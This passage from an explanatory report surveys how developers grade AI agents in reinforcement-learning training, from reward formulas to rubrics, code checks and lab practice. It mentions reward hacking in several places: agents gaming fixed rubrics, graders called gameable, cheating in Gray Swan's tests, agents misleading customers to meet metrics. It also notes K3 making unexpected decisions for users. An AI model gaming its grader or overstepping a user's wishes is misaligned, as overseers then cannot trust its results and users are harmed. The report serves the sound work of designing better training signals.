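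R = (rubric + code + α × overall) / (2 + α)

where every score is between 0 and 1, and α sets the weight of the overall score. If a request has no exact requirements, the formula leaves out the code score and divides by 1 + α. In training, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, because responses become more alike and the overall score separates them less well.

The overall score covers qualities that people might notice without a written criterion, but it comes from a model. For comparison, Weng and colleagues also trained with Skywork, an existing reward model that had learned from preferences. The table shows how well each grader ranked responses on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, and how a 7-billion-parameter model performed after training with it:

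| Grader | Ranking responses | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Writing (WritingBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | not applicable | 57.1% | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 84.1% | 56.1% | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 80.0% | 64.6% | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0% | 64.7% | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7% | 65.7% | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 85.1% | 69.2% | 59.3 |

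The preference-trained reward model improved writing almost as much as the full combination did. On tests of following exact instructions, the IFEval score fell by one point, but the IFBench score rose from 13.4% to 17.9%. The full combination reached 21.3% on IFBench.

Adding the overall score to the rubric improved ranking by 7.7 percentage points, and adding code checks improved it by only another 0.4. The code checks helped more in training, where the average over three benchmarks rose from 47.2 with the rubric alone to 47.8 with the overall score and 49.9 with code checks as well. Two of those benchmarks test compliance with exact instructions, which favours the code checks, and the overall score lost its influence as training went on.

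Code also made the rewards more consistent. Weng and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 100 requests with exact requirements and graded each group of responses ten times. Adding code raised the share of gradings in which the top response met all the requirements from 48.0% to 69.5%. It also reduced how often a response's advantage changed sign between gradings, from 18.6% to 11.8%.

The top response still broke a requirement in 30.5% of gradings. Some groups may not have contained a response that met every requirement, but the formula also has no gate to stop a failing response from ranking first. While α is 1, a response that fails every code check can still earn 2/3 if its other scores are perfect. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve severe disagreements between the scores. They tested it on written responses, where a failed check might mean a missing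 phrase, but the same averaging could reward serious harm when an agent can cancel a customer's order.

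## Why do developers disagree about which method to prefer?

Developers who combine several graders disagree about which one to rely on most. Some prefer code wherever it can work, some prefer rubrics written by experts, some rely on the product's users, and some trust only measurements of the physical world. Their advice often matches what they sell or invest in, and the sums are large. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

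### Code wherever it works

In *The Training Grounds*, Lee (2026) prefers programmatic checks to a language model acting as judge because the checks are faster, cheaper and more consistent. Lee would use a judge only when there is no other option. Lee also warns that agents learn to write answers that score well on a fixed rubric instead of solving the problem, and suggests changing the rubric as the agent trains.

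This rule covers how to grade a given task but not which tasks to train on. Lee thinks an agent trained only on tasks with known answers never learns to cope with ambiguity. For work without a known answer, such as a research report, Lee recommends a judge, a checklist or pairwise comparisons.

### Experts' rubrics for professional work

Foody (2025), Mercor's chief executive, thinks code can grade only a small part of what people do at work. *Welcome to The Era of Evals* separates objective fields, such as games, mathematics and code, from subjective ones, such as investment memos, legal briefs and therapy. Experts in a subjective field often have different but valid opinions about what good work is, and Foody sees rubrics as a way to learn from those opinions. Computer tasks such as planning a trip or answering email fall in between. Their goals tend to be vague, but a program can check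 the outcome once somebody has defined the goal.

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody goes further and says that in most fields only people can measure what the most advanced models can do. Foody compares a model checking its own slide deck for mistakes to a person grading their own homework. The exceptions are mathematics, some coding tasks, and cases where a weaker model learns from tasks that a stronger one wrote. Cybersecurity may be another, because one agent can attack a system while a second defends it, and the result shows which did well.

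Mercor, whose experts worked 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, profits from this view. Surge, Handshake and Turing have a similar interest, since Barber and Denain list them with Mercor as companies that mainly sold human-labelled data before moving into environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies mainly offer people, because they can staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire. Mechanize, whose cost argument also favours expensive tasks, sells environments too. Laboratories have the opposite incentive, and some now build more of their own environments, partly to avoid paying the vendors' margins.

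Handshake AI and Scale AI have supported rubrics through research, including BankerToolBench and the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments. Scale AI's researchers also published some of the best evidence against relying on rubrics. They found that a model trained on medical rubrics met more criteria but wrote longer, less accurate answers.

### Spending compute instead of experts' time

Will Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that sells tools for training models. In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026) calls state checks the easy case and says most real tasks lack one. For example, it isn't obvious what it means to handle a customer's refund well. Foody would hire experts to answer that, while Brown would use computing power to create most of the training signal and ask people only for the most important judgements about what they want.

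The main technique is to start from a solution and work backwards. For research tasks, it has four steps.

1. A model reads a document and writes a question that the document answers.
2. Other models confirm that the document really does answer it.
3. The developer removes the document from the task.
4. The agent gets only the question and has to find the answer by searching.

A developer with a document at hand can easily write and check a question about it, but an agent without the document will find the question hard to answer. For code, the developer can take a finished change from a real project, remove some of the files and ask the agent to restore what is missing. For business software, the developer can build a simulated version and plant the answer in its data.

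In the refund task, the developer would first decide that the lamp arrived broken, then have a model write the complaint and fill the database to match. The grader would then have the true reason and could catch attempt A's false explanation. This technique works for checking facts but much less well for judging manner, because the developer can't specify the right level of courtesy in a database.

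For the rest, Brown relies on judging in hindsight. A judge that reads a finished trajectory can see how each decision turned out, so it can assess those decisions better than the agent could at the time. If seven models agree that a step was a mistake, the developer can turn it into a rubric question, which takes less work to apply to later attempts. Brown also recommends short training runs while developers are still building an environment, because some faults in a grader appear only when an agent trains against it. Prime Intellect benefits when developers follow this advice, because it sells what they need to do so.

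### The product and its users

Brown also suggests collecting tasks from the records of agents already in use, since those records show what users ask for. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Brown's colleague Johannes Hagemann gives the example of Cursor, which makes a code editor and trained its Composer 1 model inside it, with the same tools the agent has when it works for customers. Brown adds that this makes most sense when users deal with the agent directly. A company that wants a model to write good code in many products may be better off with separate environments.

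Training inside the product makes the tasks realistic but doesn't determine how to grade them. An agent could train in Cursor's editor and still get its reward from tests. Using customers' reactions as the reward is a much bigger change. The company learns directly whether people wanted the result, without an expert having to guess, but users react only to what they notice, as in the refund task.

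### Measurements from the physical world

Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Striker Venture Partners, rejected human-made graders in general in *The RL Environment Land Grab*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML about which start-ups are worth backing. Zhan argued that start-ups selling environments are really selling human feedback inside a simulator. In Zhan's view, people give opinions rather than measurements, so the environments they build are "gameable by construction", and a lasting signal has to come from the world itself. Zhan's examples are Periodic Labs, which tests new materials in experiments, and Skild, whose robots learn from real-world feedback.

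People choose what to measure, and an agent can improve a measurement without doing what they wanted. This applies even to a measurement such as a material's strength, which doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent describes the material. Foody also expects AI systems to learn eventually from signals such as pupils' test scores and completed sales, but a tutor can raise scores by drilling pupils for one exam, and a sales agent can complete sales by misleading customers. Foody thinks people will still have to guide how the agent teaches or sells, so Foody and Zhan differ more about what to build now than about where training will end up.

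Physical feedback is also hard to use for office work, because GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. A laboratory can make eight samples of a material, but a bank cannot send one client eight versions of a proposal to see which wins the deal. A grader that an agent could exploit may still be useful, because some models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

### What laboratories report doing

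Laboratories' technical reports describe using a mixture of grading methods. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses fixed rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek-R1 relied on reward models, but DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output a single number. It now writes rubrics, and the model in training uses them to grade its own work. Reinforcement learning improves the model's grading along with its performance on the tasks. DeepSeek says this makes scoring very robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations.

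DeepSeek's practice therefore fits Lee's rule about code and Foody's preference for rubrics, but conflicts with Foody's warning about models that grade their own work. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because deciding whether a report meets a written criterion is easier than noticing an unexpected mistake. But a model that is both agent and judge could still miss the same faults in both roles.

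DeepSeek also avoids having to fit every kind of task into one training run. It trains a separate specialist for each field with its own reward signals, then has a single model learn from the specialists. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, also describes separate training for different kinds of work, with these settings:

| Setting | Knowledge work | Tool use | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
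| Attempts per task | 32 | 128 | 32 |
| Tasks per batch | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| Attempts subject to a penalty on tool calls | All | Correct ones only | Correct ones only |

A penalty that applies only to correct attempts requires a grader that can tell which attempts are correct. Tool use and search therefore probably have a pass-or-fail check, while knowledge work probably gets a graded score. The large groups of attempts for tool use would suit a pass-or-fail check, because larger groups are less likely to consist entirely of failures.

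The Chinese company Moonshot also rewards how its agents work, but only for a time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced a model that can split a complex task among several sub-agents working at once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward for the agent that coordinates them:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

Here r_perf is the outcome of the task, r_parallel rewards finishing faster than one agent working alone would, and r_finish rewards having every sub-agent complete its work, which discourages the agent from launching sub-agents that serve no purpose. Early in training, the agent hardly ever uses sub-agents, so rewarding the outcome alone can't teach it to use them. The two bonuses encourage it to start, and their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, then fall to zero so that only the outcome is rewarded. Moonshot has not published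 enough detail for others to reproduce the method.

Much of the public disagreement therefore arises because developers have different tasks in mind. Lee, Foody, Brown and DeepSeek would all let code check a database record, but not grade a legal brief on its own. They disagree about how to grade tasks that fall between these two, and about how much of the grading a model can do without experts. Researchers can test some of the assumptions behind these disagreements.

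### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

If skill learned on tasks that code can grade carries over to other tasks, a developer could train mainly on code-graded tasks and still expect better slide decks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's November 2026 tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

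The models are getting better at judgement too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A model can presumably clear that bar without being useful to METR's researchers. The improvement could come from skill in coding and mathematics slowly carrying over, or from laboratories training more on open-ended work. METR tested finished models whose training included many kinds of task, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

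Other comparisons have the same limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Newsroom America also reports OpenAI's finding that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more checkable ones in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap by using benchmark scores to estimate how long a task each model could complete with 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as the figure for internal work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. But real work also involves vague instructions and unfamiliar systems, so difficulty of checking is only one possible cause of the gap.

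Training on one kind of task and testing on another gives better evidence, and a few results come close to doing this. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve a model's other abilities less than other tasks do. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained agents to search for answers to synthetic questions, then tested them on writing research reports. The 30-billion-parameter version beat several agents that companies had trained on private data. However, the training reward already included a rubric for citations, and a model graded the reports using a rubric. Foody says that training GLM 4.7 on Mercor's professional tasks raised its scores not only in corporate law but also on GDPval and on an earlier Mercor benchmark without simulated offices. In both cases, skill carried over between related kinds of work, which is a weaker result than carrying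 over from mathematics to slide decks would be.

### How much error can training bear?

Foody objects to criteria written by a model, arguing that training cannot work when half of them are wrong. Models did learn from very noisy rewards in the experiments described earlier, but the errors in those rewards were random, while a wrong criterion is wrong in the same way for every attempt.

Suppose a model writes four equally weighted criteria for the refund task. Two correctly require the right refund for the lamp and an email that gives the true reason. The other two wrongly require the email to offer a discount and to have at least 300 words. An agent that satisfies only the correct criteria earns 0.5, but so does an agent that writes a long email with a discount and never refunds the lamp. If the long email is easier, the agent will probably learn to write it first. So even if training can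 tolerate random errors, that isn't a reason to accept bad criteria.

Brown is more optimistic about catching such behaviour. A judge reading the finished attempt will often recognise reward hacking that a person would spot at a glance, even though telling the agent not to cheat may not prevent it. But the medical experiments showed that even a strong judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

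### Can a model write criteria for work it cannot do?

Foody argues that measuring work beyond a model's ability takes someone more capable than the model. Brown's techniques avoid this by giving the model that writes the task or the criteria information the agent won't have, such as the source document, the finished code or how the attempt ended. The *Rubrics as Rewards* results fit this approach, because a model's rubrics worked better when it had seen a reference answer. But for a new kind of legal memo, someone has to write the reference answer, and that may still require a lawyer.

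Training can also improve the criteria a model writes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used human preferences to train a model to write a rubric for each research question. The researchers then trained the same research agent with rubrics from different sources. The agent produced the best reports on every measure when trained with this model's rubrics, ahead of rubrics by GPT-5 and general rubrics by people. This shows that a model can learn to write useful criteria. It doesn't show that a model can replace Mercor's experts, who write criteria for each task, because the human-written rubrics in the comparison were general.

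### Can people write down what good work is?

Even experts often disagree about which of two reports is better. Zhan sees these disagreements as a defect in the signal, while Foody thinks rubrics should capture them. Who is right depends on the task. Testing a material's strength is much better than asking people's opinions of it, but a poster is meant to appeal to people, so their opinions measure how well it works.

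Office work has some of both, and an agent can score well yet have faults that matter to users. Kimi's launch post for K3, Moonshot's model from July 2026, reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on BrowseComp, where agents search the web for definite answers. On GDPval-AA, which compares office work in pairs, K3 was rated 1668, below Fable 5 at 1760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1748. The 92-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 implies that Fable 5's work would win about 63% of their comparisons. Moonshot also says that K3 is noticeably worse to use than either rival.

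Moonshot emphasised long, difficult tasks in K3's training, and the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when the user's wishes are unclear. Moonshot advises customers who need firm limits to write them into K3's instructions. A developer could also write such a limit as a rubric criterion, for example "the agent asks before cancelling an order". People may need to see an agent overstep before they think of the rule, but they can write it down afterwards.
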